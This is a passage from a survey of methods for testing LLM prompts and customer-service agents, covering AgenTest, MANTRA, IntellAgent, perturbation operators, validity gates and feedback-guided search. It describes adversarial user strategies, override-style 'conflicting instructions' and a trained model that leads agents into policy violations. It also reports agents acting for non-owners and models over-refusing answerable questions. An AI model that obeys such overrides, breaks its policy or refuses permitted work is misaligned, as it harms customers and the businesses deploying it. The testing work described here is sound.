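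The main comparison has a similar problem. It uses a higher share of failures as a sign of better tests, but a generator can raise that share without finding any more faults. The measure does make some sense, since a test that every model passes reveals no fault.

One way to build a test is to use an input that the prompt was never meant to handle. A test from PromptPex asks for the tag of "shenative", an invented word, in the sentence "The truth was uncertain, shenative." The paper praises this test as creative and valid, and criticises the direct generator for using the number 12 as a word, but elsewhere it counts invented words as invalid inputs. A judge model rated almost all the tests valid, but it checked them against the input specification that PromptPex itself had extracted.

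Failures can also come from a gap in the prompt. The headline "Google announces groundbreaking quantum computing progress" fits both technology and business. The news prompt doesn't specify whether an article can have two categories, so a model that names both hasn't clearly done anything wrong. The test shouldn't count against the model, but it's still useful to the developer, who can now decide whether to allow two categories.

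Repetition also inflates the share. Ten inputs that all produce an unwanted "Output:" count as ten failures, although the developer can probably fix them all by adding one line. A better measure is the number of different rules for which a person has confirmed a violation.

### Finding rules for an agent

Quan and colleagues use that measure for AgenTest, which turns each rule into a separate test target. They tried it on the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations.

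AgenTest takes rules from the system prompt, the tool definitions and a language model's general knowledge of the industry. The tool definitions mainly provide rules about formats, permitted values and the order of steps. For example, if a cancellation tool needs a value that only a lookup tool can return, the lookup has to come first. This rule doesn't apply if the customer could supply the value.

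General knowledge adds rules that nobody wrote down, for example that an agent shouldn't change the settings of a phone line after closing it. To filter out invented rules, AgenTest has a language model point to the data field, tool parameter or sentence that defines each concept in an inferred rule, and a program checks that this definition exists. The rule "all passengers must be eligible to travel on the selected flight" fails the check because the airline's data and instructions contain no notion of eligibility, so no conversation could show that an agent had broken it.

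This filter doesn't check whether the business wants the rule. A rule against delivering to post-office boxes might pass because the data contains addresses, even though the shop is willing to deliver to those boxes.

After removing duplicates and filtering, AgenTest had 369 rules.

### Negating the whole condition

Many rules allow an action under some conditions and forbid it otherwise. The airline lets a customer cancel if at least one of these holds:

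- the customer booked within the last 24 hours (B);
- the airline cancelled the flight (A);
- the reservation is for a business flight (F);
- the customer has insurance (I), and it covers the reason for cancelling (R).

In logical notation, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the condition for cancelling is

C = B ∨ A ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ R)

and the agent must refuse when

¬C = ¬B ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬F ∧ (¬I ∨ ¬R)

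Suppose a tester wants a case where the agent must refuse to cancel, and picks a reservation from last week, which makes B false. If the reservation is for a business flight, the customer may still cancel. An agent that correctly cancels it will fail the test, and one that refuses because it has overlooked the business-flight exception will pass. A case that tests the prohibition must have none of the four grounds for cancelling.

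AgenTest therefore derives six scenarios from this rule. In four of them, one of the grounds holds and the agent may cancel. In the other two, the first three grounds are absent, and the customer either has no insurance or has insurance that doesn't cover the reason.

The refund rule is easier to negate because "and" joins its conditions. The purchase must be at most 30 days old and cost at most 100 dollars. A purchase that fails either condition can't be refunded automatically, so the tester can move the kettle's purchase date to day 31 and leave its price alone.

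### Given, When, Then

AgenTest writes each scenario in *Given-When-Then* form, a template from behaviour-driven development, in which software teams describe requirements as concrete situations. "Given" states the conditions, "When" the request or event, and "Then" what the agent must, may or must not do.

| Part | Flight cancellation | Kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The customer booked last week, the airline has not cancelled, the flight is not a business flight, and the customer has no insurance | The customer bought a kettle for 60 dollars 31 days ago |
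| When | The customer asks to cancel | The customer asks for the money back |
| Then | The agent must not cancel | The agent must not pay a refund |

The four scenarios that allow cancellation end in "may", and AgenTest does not require an agent to do what it is only permitted to do. An agent that refuses every cancellation therefore passes all six scenarios.

Splitting the 369 rules in this way gave 551 narrower ones, which Quan and colleagues call refined specifications. Two authors checked them, with a third annotator settling disagreements, and found 88.0 percent correct. All the rules from tool definitions were correct, as were 91.2 percent of those from system prompts and 80.6 percent of those from general knowledge. Of the 66 incorrect rules, 30 had no support in their source, 19 contradicted the instructions or tool documentation, and 17 had lost a condition. One of the 17 allowed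 the airline's agent to compensate a gold member who hadn't complained about a delay or cancellation.

### Setting up the situation

If the customer in a test claims to have bought a kettle 31 days ago, the shop's database must contain that purchase. Otherwise the agent will refuse because it finds no order, and the test will pass without checking whether the agent applies the 30-day limit.

AgenTest makes the "Given" part true before the conversation begins. A language model separates it into facts in the database, facts the customer brings to the conversation, and facts about who owns what. It writes each database fact as a table, a field, an operator and a value, such as

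⟨orders, status, =, delivered⟩

A program checks that the table and field exist and looks for a record that meets all the conditions. If it finds none, it changes an existing record to meet them. For a test about ownership, it chooses a record that belongs to another customer.

This worked for 504 of the 551 rules. It failed for 26 because the rule itself was wrong, and for 21 because the database couldn't represent the necessary state, such as a phone line that has moved to another provider. The setup therefore caught 26 of the 66 wrong rules, but the other 40 still became test cases.

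### Simulated users

A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the customer. In AgenTest, it receives a customer's identifier, the relevant order or reservation numbers, a goal, and any facts it should mention. If the test involves someone else's reservation, it doesn't receive that person's private details.

By default, the simulated user is cooperative. It states its request and the relevant facts at the start, answers questions, and confirms when the agent asks. If the conversation stalls, it prompts the agent once, and it stops once the agent has finished or refused. The simulation was dependable in this study, with the user stating the necessary facts and triggering the rule in 1,503 of 1,512 conversations with agents running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

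Cooperative customers rarely bring out mistakes, however. Quan and colleagues therefore wrote 67 interaction strategies, grouped by the kind of constraint they put under pressure. Five of them could work like this in the shop:

| Constraint | Strategy | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Fail a condition by a narrow margin | The customer asks on day 31 |
| Confirmation | Consent before the agent lists the details | "Yes to whatever it comes to, just do it" |
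| Quantity limit | Reveal an over-limit item only when asked | The customer first mentions a kettle, and only later a 180-dollar coffee machine |
| Order of steps | Supply a value the agent should look up | The customer states a purchase date that the agent should check |
| Ownership | Ask for an action on another user's object | The customer wants a refund for a neighbour's order |

The researchers kept only strategies that leave good and bad behaviour distinguishable. Before running a case, AgenTest also replays a sequence of tool calls that complies with the rules, and drops the case if the sequence fails. This prevents a faulty setup from being mistaken for a rule violation.

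Each of the 504 rules was tested in one conversation with the cooperative user and two that used a strategy. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cooperative conversations exposed violations of 6 rules, while all three rounds together exposed violations of 89. The full method had three times as many conversations. But even if two more cooperative rounds had each exposed violations of 6 more rules, the total would have been 18, so the strategies clearly matter.

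How AgenTest chooses among the strategies matters much less. It records which strategies have exposed mistakes and favours them in later rounds. Choosing at random still exposed violations of 84 rules, five fewer than with this record, and that difference could easily be chance. A team copying the method could start with the list of strategies and add the selection mechanism later.

### The hybrid oracle

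Before each conversation starts, AgenTest decides what to check. It turns requirements about values, database states and the order of events into small programs. A judge checks requirements about the conversation, such as whether the customer has agreed. The judge has to support its verdict with quotations, and a program checks that these occur in the recorded conversation. If they don't, the verdict is left undecided.

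In the cooperative conversations, programs carried out 492 of the 579 checks. The researchers reviewed all 1,512 conversations on DeepSeek-V4-Flash by hand and agreed with the oracle on 1,476. They confirmed 161 (82.6 percent) of the 195 violations the oracle had reported. The other 34 were false alarms, so the remaining two of the 36 disagreements were apparently violations it had missed.

False alarms were much more common where real violations were rare. Reviewers confirmed 142 of 157 reports from the conversations with strategies, but only 19 of 38 from the cooperative conversations (the cooperative figures are calculated by subtraction from the totals). A team that runs AgenTest on an agent with few faults should therefore expect to discard a larger share of its reports.

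### Violations that the final state does not show

The agents violated 121 of the rules with the second model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, and 89 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Quan and colleagues counted each violated rule once, no matter how many conversations the agents broke it in. They excluded the ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn because the agents broke it so often, including in 69.3 percent of the cooperative conversations on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

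Checking only the final database would have missed about 60 percent of the conversations with a confirmed violation. In these conversations, the agent either changed nothing or left the database in a state that a correct conversation could also have produced. For example, Alice asks for an extra bag on Bob's reservation, and the agent adds it and charges Bob's card. The database would look the same if Bob had asked, so an oracle can detect the violation only if it also checks who made the request.

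The agent in this example may not have broken its specification, because the airline's instructions require it to identify the customer but never say that the customer must own the reservation. Of the 89 rules violated with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 were unwritten in this way, as were 44 of the 121 violated with Qwen-3.8-Flash. Quan and colleagues count these as defects of the agent as a whole, which a business could repair by changing the prompt or the tools. That is fair, because an airline would want to stop strangers from spending Bob's money. But a tester who reports conformity with the written specification should count only the violated rules that were written down, which number 44 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 77 for Qwen-3.8-Flash.

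The two agents also failed in different ways. Qwen-3.8-Flash tried but failed to follow 45 of the written rules, compared with 17 for the other agent. Results for one model are therefore a poor guide to another, even when the prompt and tools stay the same.

### Other ways to choose cases

AgenTest targets one rule at a time, so it can miss mistakes that arise when a customer wants several things at once. Other tools combine rules from the start. *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) represents a company's policies as a graph and chooses combinations by a weighted random walk, moving from one policy to another and favouring some links over others. It then generates a scenario and a database for each combination. *EDGEGEN* instead enumerates combinations of rules for the customer's request to challenge, and checks that each resulting task is feasible in its database.

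*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides a manual into passages and links those that refer to one another. To choose test cases, the tool samples groups of connected passages, favouring parts of the manual that earlier cases have covered less. Small groups produce simple tasks, and passages from distant chapters produce harder ones. In one example, a company manual covers items in stock in one passage and orders from outside in another. If an employee wants a monitor that is in stock, the agent must not create a purchase order.

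MANTRA checks only tool calls, and it has a language model write the checks. To catch errors in the checks, the model separately writes a formal description of what the passages allow. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints, then looks for sequences of up to 16 tool calls on which the checks and the description give different results. A language model proposes repairs, and the search starts again.

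The form of a check can change its meaning. MANTRA distinguishes "if the agent pays a refund, it must have looked up the order first" from "the agent must look up the order and then pay the refund". An agent that never pays passes the first check but fails the second. The first therefore suits a rule that limits what the agent may do, while the second is better when the customer is owed money.

MANTRA kept 285 of 703 generated cases, about 41 percent. For a cabin-safety manual of more than 16,000 words, it kept 43 of 164. Anand and colleagues left out the unresolved cases instead of repairing them by hand. They inspected all the cases that had passed automatically and removed a few, but found none where the model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the formal description. This is reassuring because the solver can't detect such mistakes.

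When Quan and colleagues ran these tools on the τ²-bench agents, AgenTest found the most violations:

| Test source | Violated rules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Violated rules, Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks supplied with τ²-bench | 5 | 8 |
| MANTRA | 6 | 12 |
| IntellAgent (airline and retail only) | 20 | 41 |
| AgenTest | 89 | 121 |

The comparison favours AgenTest in some respects. The counts are based on AgenTest's own list of rules, and MANTRA ran without a simulated user, so its tests could not produce a violation of the duty to confirm. AgenTest still has a large lead over IntellAgent, even on the two agents that both tools tested (64 to 20 and 89 to 41), partly because IntellAgent kept finding the same fault. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 70 of IntellAgent's 93 conversations with a confirmed violation broke the same rule, which forbids stating information that neither the customer nor a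 tool has provided.

The other methods found violations of 20 rules on the first model and 25 on the second that AgenTest missed. AgenTest had tested all of these rules without exposing a violation. Most of the missed violations arose in longer tasks, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation in the same conversation. This is a reason for the shop to add some cases in which a customer wants to return a kettle, complain about a toaster and change an address in one conversation.

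The reviewers also confirmed only 16 of the 281 failures that MANTRA reported on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although its checks are programs that always return the same result for the same sequence of tool calls. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of failure. In Anand and colleagues' tests, 76 percent of the failed checks involved a missing tool call. An agent that stops halfway to ask a question fails such a check without necessarily breaking a rule.

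Komoravolu and Mrini (2026), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, start from suspected weaknesses instead of a list of rules. Their tool, ATA, examines the agent's code, interviews its developer and searches the literature for problems in similar systems. It then tests each suspected weakness in a series of conversations and adjusts the difficulty as it goes. After a conversation of difficulty d that a judge scores s, both on a scale from 1 to 10, ATA calculates

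q = d + 3 · (2σ((s − 5.5)/2) − 1)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ATA keeps q between 1 and 10. If an agent scores 8.5 on a first test of difficulty 5.5, the next test has a difficulty of about 7.4. Later on, ATA averages the q values of all the tests so far, giving more weight to those with scores near 5.5, because very easy and very hard tests reveal less about where the agent's limit lies.

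Komoravolu and Mrini compared ATA with ten professional annotators on a travel planner and an agent that writes encyclopedia articles. A run of ATA took 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators' round took ten days including scheduling. Five annotators complained about the travel planner's tone, which ATA didn't flag. ATA tested problems that the annotators hadn't raised, such as contradictory requests, but the travel planner handled those well, scoring 8.9 out of 10. The same model writes and judges ATA's conversations, so when judging, it may overlook the same problems it didn't think to test. Because ATA doesn't work from a list of rules, a developer can't use it to find out which parts of a policy remain untested.

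Instead of choosing test cases, *PROBE* (2026) trains a small model to lead an agent into breaking a policy, using practice conversations of increasing difficulty. The method still needs a list of policy categories, as well as programs that recognise violations. These programs determine what the model learns to look for, and *PROBE* acknowledges that they may miss violations that depend on meaning. For example, they might miss a promise to the kettle's owner that "a colleague will make an exception".

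## Changing the wording and context of a request

Once testers have a seed case, they can change its wording, its context or the facts behind it. Before running the tests, they have to work out how, if at all, each change should affect the system's decision.

### Three relations

Let x be a request together with the facts behind it, t(x) the altered version, and d the agent's decision. The specification can require one of three outcomes:

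| What should happen | Relation | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| The decision stays the same | d(t(x)) = d(x) | The customer misspells "kettle" |
| The decision changes in a stated direction | d(x) = refund ⇒ d(t(x)) = no refund | The purchase date moves from day 29 to day 31 |
| The agent refuses or asks a question | d(t(x)) ∈ {refuse, ask} | The customer has bought two kettles and doesn't say which one leaks |

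The right relation can depend on where the agent gets a fact. If the tester changes the purchase date in the shop's records from 29 to 31 days ago, the agent should stop granting the refund. If the records show 31 days in both versions and only the customer's message changes, to claim that they bought the kettle last week, the agent should refuse both times. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests chat assistants with simulated users. In 12 of its 132 customer-service cases, the customer misremembers a fact and the record contradicts them.

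When the decision should change, the two cases should differ in only one deciding fact. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) sets this condition for pairs of boundary cases. A 60-dollar kettle on day 29 and a 180-dollar coffee machine on day 31 differ in both price and date, so an agent that respects the price limit but ignores dates would handle both correctly. In a cleaner example from *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), lowering a holding company's stake from 26 to 24 percent reverses the correct action.

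Cases close to a limit can be much harder than ordinary ones. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026), a Korean business model made the right decision in about 94 percent of cases under familiar policies. On policy boundaries it had not seen, it chose the right action in 71 percent of cases without reasoning first and 88 percent with reasoning. A tester should therefore run the agent with the same reasoning setting customers will get.

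In *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) combine CheckList's invariance and directional tests into one requirement, "selective robustness", which a model meets only if it passes both. They fix the direction of the expected change before seeing any results. In their experiment, a model plays a hospital manager who can keep emergency supplies or transfer them to another hospital. They expected more transfers when one regional arrangement covered both hospitals than when each had its own.

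In one experiment, the same facts appeared as prose, bullet points, a table and a second prose version. In one setting with separate arrangements, GPT-5.6 Terra chose the transfer with a probability of 89.9 percent for the second prose version and at most 0.9 percent for the other three. No independent readers had checked that the four versions meant the same thing, so an unnoticed difference in meaning may explain part of the gap.

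Tests for refusals also need a counterpart that the model should answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions in two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one without it. A model is wrong to decline the first version or to pick an option in the second. In the shop example, the counterpart to the customer with two kettles is a customer with one, whom the agent should not ask which kettle leaks.

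### Operators for text

An *operator* is a procedure that turns x into t(x). Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, groups operators into seven families. Here they are applied to the kettle:

| Family | Altered request | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The kettle you sold me drips. Please refund me." | Same |
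| Typing errors | "My ketle leeks and I woud like my mony back" | Same |
| Formatting | The original words, set out as a list | Same |
| Irrelevant context | The customer adds that her sister prefers tea bags | Same |
| Longer context | Twenty messages about delivery times come first | Same |
| Conflicting instructions | On day 31, the customer tells the agent to disregard the time limit | Same (no refund) |
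| Missing or impossible premise | The customer wants a refund for a kettle bought on 30 February | Ask or refuse |

The effect of these operators varies by family and by model. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied several of them to six multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the falls in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful operator in each group:

| Group | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
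|---|---|---|
| Changes to words, such as typing errors and extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Both models now have successors, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The typing errors were also much denser than in most customers' messages, since each word had a 50 percent chance of containing one by default. The small effect of paraphrases on Claude also calls for some caution, because GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewording may standardise the language and make questions easier. A tester who wants to know how an agent handles "kettle drips everywhere, want a refund" should collect real messages or at least ask the model for curt paraphrases.

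The effects of these operators can also compound. When Romanou and colleagues applied two in a row in tests of the small model Qwen3-8B, accuracy on one benchmark fell by up to about 45 percent, and the order of the operators affected the result.

Researchers disagree about whether longer context lowers performance by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell even when the added text was only blank space. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still answered 96 to 99 percent of questions correctly. When the filler was similar sentences, some with a different code for the same river, accuracy fell to between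 11 and 21 percent.

Liu also found that blank space is a poor substitute for neutral text. On a general-knowledge benchmark, adding 4,096 tokens of blank space cut the same model's accuracy from 59 to 36 percent, while neutral text cut it only to 57.5 percent. This weakens the evidence that length itself lowers accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether length harms reasoning. Both studies used small models.

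For the shop's agent, a second kettle in the order history is probably a harder test than a long chat about the weather. But it may also change the right decision, because the agent may now have to ask which kettle leaks. A tester who counts every changed decision as a failure would then penalise an agent that correctly asks.

Conflicting instructions raise a similar problem, since the right decision depends on who gives them. The shop can suspend the 30-day limit but a customer can't, though the customer can still ask for a reply in French. The tester needs to know the specification's order of authority before choosing a relation.

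Many variants of one request still count as one case. *R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026), a test of sales agents, combines three levels of formality with four two-way choices, such as the channel and the customer's stance, to make 3 × 2⁴ = 48 versions of each policy case. Qin and Zhao warn that their 2,016 pairs of tests are correlated versions of only 42 cases.

### Checking that the meaning survived

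Testers use four kinds of validity gate to catch alterations that accidentally change the request, and each has its own blind spots.

*Similarity scores* take the fewest resources. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a program computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. The variant passes if the score is above a threshold. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a gate of this kind in a production system. The gate passed all 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" gave a score of 0.96, against a threshold of 0.60.

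This is because one word can often reverse an instruction, while a faithful rewording may replace nearly every word. The gate did worst on edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity. It did somewhat better on negation, but still no better than chance. Frias audited only one deployed system, on small sets of examples, but *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes the same problem with a different embedding model. In that paper, a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with "very well" added and 0.98 to its negation.

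Romanou and colleagues cite an average cosine similarity of 0.962 as evidence that their operators preserve meaning. This is weak evidence if "withhold" and "administer" can score about the same, although that comparison used a different embedding model. Their checks by people and a judge are much better evidence.

*Entailment checks* use a model to decide whether one text follows from another. A paraphrase needs the check in both directions. "I want my money back in cash today" entails "I want my money back", but not the reverse, so a one-way check could accept a paraphrase that adds a demand. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) combines a two-way entailment check with a judge and a limit on shared vocabulary, which removes paraphrases that barely differ from the original. When irrelevant context is added, the check can only require that the new request entails the original, because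 the original can't entail the added sentence.

Entailment models don't reliably fix the weakness of similarity scores. Frias tried replacing similarity scores with an entailment model, which scored 0.83 on the first set of examples but 0.53 on a set written separately, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second set had only 40 examples, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71.

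*Judges* can take the purpose of the test into account, but their verdicts depend on the question they are asked. In Romanou and colleagues' study, the judge had to say whether each variant kept the same right answer and the necessary information. It rejected only 5 of 2,400 variants, including some where an operator had damaged a phrase like "greater than". *perturber* (2026), a service that generates variants, used a judge to compare meanings directly, and that judge accepted all the formatting changes but only 74 percent of the changes to words.

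Judges can also be lenient about numbers. *NumPert* (2025) found a model that treated a claim of 330,000 dollars as only slightly different from evidence of 300,000. A judge that did the same might accept a variant in which a 100-dollar toaster costs 110 dollars, and miss that the purchase no longer qualifies for a refund.

Rewording a request can also change how a model judges borderline cases. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models label whether an automatic verifier could check each statement. After rewording that kept the meaning the same, Claude Opus changed its label for 33 percent of the borderline statements and 5 percent of the clear ones.

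*People* are the usual reference for the other three, but they also disagree. Romanou and colleagues' three experts agreed about 89 percent of the time. Human review is still worthwhile because a few bad items can greatly distort a result. In *FormInv* (2026), a test of reworded mathematical statements, removing seven invalid items cut the failure rate for one type of rewording from 22 to about 11 percent.

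Boundary values need a separate check, because ordinary speech is less precise than a policy. Most readers would accept "about a month ago" as a paraphrase of "29 days ago", but it no longer shows whether the customer qualifies. The test still works if the agent reads the date from the order record, but not if the message is the only source. A program should therefore compare all amounts, dates and comparison words with those in the original request before any model judges the rest.

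### How bad alterations become false alarms

Cho and colleagues, in their large study of metamorphic relations mentioned earlier, show what happens when such errors aren't caught. The average failure rate was 18 percent, but rates for the 36 relations ranged from 0 to 80 percent. The relation with the highest rate swaps two entities and expects the opposite relationship, as when "A is B's parent" becomes "B is A's child".

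The manual inspection covered equal numbers of failures from each combination of model, task and relation. The false-alarm rate of about 38 percent is therefore an average over those combinations, and the rate among all reported failures may differ.

The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the text too much or too little. For example, one operator for spelling mistakes changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Other false alarms arose when the program compared answers. It sometimes treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different, or counted "son" and "successor" as a contradiction although both correctly described how Charles II was related to Charles I.

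Repeating a test doesn't expose mistakes in how the input was altered. Cho and colleagues reran failed tests until each had ten runs. The test failed every time for 21 percent of the real faults and 46 percent of the false alarms caused by a bad alteration. If the altered message asks for something else, a good agent will keep giving a different answer. Someone therefore still has to read the altered input, even when the test fails in every run.

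### Golsefid's severity scale

Most operators can be applied lightly or heavily, and a single failure rate doesn't show how much disturbance a system can tolerate. Golsefid therefore tested models on 100 grade-school arithmetic word problems from the public benchmark GSM8K, altered at five levels of severity.

A language model generated 5,673 candidates across the seven families. Automatic gates checked the quantities and the meaning or, for the last family, that the question had no answer. 4,473 candidates (78.9 percent) passed.

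A model asked for a heavy rewording may produce a light one. Golsefid therefore measured how much each text had changed and assigned levels accordingly, so that a candidate requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2. The measure is

m = 1 − 2M/T

where M is the number of matching characters and T the combined length of the two texts. Five families use it, each with its own boundaries between levels. Conflicting instructions have a separate scale, from a mild suggestion to a claim of administrator authority. The levels for unanswerable questions are simply five different types.

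Golsefid summarises the results with two measures. *Stability* is accuracy weighted by the amount of change:

Stability = Σ cᵢmᵢ / Σ mᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the model answers test i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, with partial scores possible for unanswerable questions. Suppose a model passes a variant with m = 0.1 and fails one with m = 0.4. Its accuracy is 0.5, but its Stability is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

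The *Collapse Point* is the lowest level k at which accuracy falls below 80 percent of the model's accuracy on the unaltered problems, L₀:

CP = min{k : acc(Lₖ) < 0.8 · acc(L₀)}

The table gives the Stability of the four models, with the Collapse Point in brackets where there was one. The first row shows plain accuracy on the unaltered problems.

| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
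|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered problems | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Typing errors | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 (2) |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant context | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 (1) | 0.73 |
| Longer context | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 (3) | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 (5) | 0.74 (5) | 0.69 (2) | 0.56 (4) |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.70 (3) | 0.66 (3) | 0.71 (3) | 0.77 (5) |

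Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini scored only five points apart on the unaltered problems, but extra context greatly lowered GPT-4o mini's score and hardly affected Gemini's. All four models' scores collapsed under conflicting instructions, but none did under paraphrasing or formatting changes.

The models correctly handled 92 to 95 percent of the questions with missing information. On questions with impossible premises, Phi-4 mini was correct 47 percent of the time and the other three only 7 to 8 percent. Most of the time they did the arithmetic and returned a number, although the prompt told them to explain why such a question had no answer.

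Stability gives more weight to changes that alter more characters, but the number of changed characters is a poor guide to difficulty. Pages of neutral filler may do no harm, while one short sentence with a conflicting purchase date can badly confuse a model. For unanswerable questions, the Collapse Point depends on the order in which Golsefid listed the five types, so a collapse at level 3 means only that the model did badly on the third type but not on the first two.

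The results are also weak evidence of how a current refund agent would behave. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and each problem is a single message with one correct number, no policy to interpret and no tools to use. The 4,473 tests come from only 100 problems, which the models may have seen in training. GPT-4o mini, one of the four models under test, also judged the answers to the unanswerable questions. The method would transfer to a refund agent more easily than the results, provided the shop defines its own levels, such as the number of irrelevant orders in the customer's history.

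### When newer models refuse too much

Some recent models make the opposite mistake and decline questions they could answer. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests financial knowledge with multiple-choice questions about January to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra answered 53.8 percent correctly when it had to choose one of four options, about twice the rate expected from guessing. When it could also say it didn't know, it declined 96.4 percent of the questions and answered 98.4 percent of the rest correctly.

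*EarthRecord* (2026), a test with satellite images, found a similar pattern. Ten models each reported insufficient evidence in at least 30 of 36 runs where the evidence was missing. But on answerable questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra declined to answer in 58.5 percent of runs, usually after only two or three tool calls. When it answered, it was right 98 percent of the time. GPT-6 Sol declined in 8.1 percent of these runs, and 77.9 percent of its answers were right.

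A test suite based only on Golsefid's last family would give a very cautious agent an excellent score, so the shop also needs complete, ordinary requests in the same wording.

### Search guided by the system's answers

The operators described so far produce the same variants however the system responds. *Feedback-guided search* uses each response to choose the next variant. It looks for the alteration t that solves

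maximise F(f(t(x))) subject to V(x, t(x)) = 1

where f is the system under test, F measures how badly its response breaks the rule, and V is the validity gate, which returns 1 if the variant still makes the same request. F might be the probability of a wrong refund or a judge's score. A graded score helps the search more than a plain pass or fail, because it shows which unsuccessful variants came close.

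*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searches for rewordings that lead models to make things up. A judge accepts a rewording only if it and the original question entail each other and have the same correct answer. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses explanations of a model's output to guide changes to the input, then checks the meaning of the changed input.

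The number of failures found depends on the *search budget*, the number of attempts the tester allows. Even without any learning, if each attempt has an independent probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent, this is about 10 percent after 10 attempts and 63 percent after 100. A search that learns from its attempts can do better. Reporting that a search broke the agent on 60 percent of the seed cases therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts. Romanou and colleagues' figures for the most harmful operator have a mild form of the same problem, since a group with more operators has more chances to contain a harmful one.

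Optimisation also selects for mistakes by the validity gate and the judge. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 rewordings of the kettle request, of which 900 are valid and 100 are invalid because they change the request. The agent fails on 1 percent of the valid ones, giving 9 real failures. The gate wrongly accepts only 5 of the 100 invalid ones, but the agent's correct responses to those 5 look like failures, so 5 of the 14 reported failures are false alarms.

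That calculation assumes no search. A search rewarded for every apparent failure will produce more variants like those five, because changing the request is often easier than making the agent err. It can exploit F in the same way. If the judge mistakes any polite mention of a colleague for a promised exception, the search will favour messages that lead the agent to mention colleagues.

A tester can limit this by checking the reported failures with a second judge not used in the search, and by having people read a sample. When comparing two versions of an agent, the tester should also run a new search against each with the same budget. Rerunning the old agent's worst messages on its replacement shows whether those failures still occur, but the replacement may have different weaknesses that only a new search would find.

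## Changing an agent's instructions, memory and tools

Besides the customer's message, an agent reads the policy in its instructions, notes from earlier conversations, descriptions of its tools and the results those tools return. An agent that correctly handles every wording of the kettle request may still give a refund on day 31 if it has retrieved last year's returns policy.

An early mistake also changes what the agent sees afterwards. If it opens the wrong order, the date, price and confirmation message will all concern the wrong purchase. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and scientific data analysis. After their first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5 percent of runs, and in 38.5 percent they never noticed the error. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times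 as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Hard tasks probably explain some of this because they cause many separate mistakes, so the ratio may overstate how much one mistake contributes to the next.

Feedback made a large difference to whether agents recovered from mistakes. Programming agents often missed their mistakes but recovered because feedback from their environment revealed the errors, while computer-use agents noticed their mistakes but stayed stuck. A refund tool that accepts any valid order number would not alert an agent that had entered the wrong one.

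### Four inputs and three kinds of change

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, change one of four inputs at a time: the user's message, the procedure (policies and working instructions), the earlier context (chat history, summaries and memory) or the tool contract (the names, descriptions and formats of the tools). The change can leave information out, add irrelevant information or introduce an error. This gives 12 families, which could look like this in the shop:

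| Input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | No order number | A long story about an earlier delivery | A misspelled product name |
| Procedure | No step for asking the customer to confirm | An old returns procedure beside the current one | "Pay, then ask for confirmation" |
| Earlier context | No purchase date in the chat summary | A discussion of another customer's toaster | The toaster's price next to the kettle |
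| Tool contract | No mention of a required field | A second refund tool that doesn't exist | "refund-order" instead of "refund_order" |

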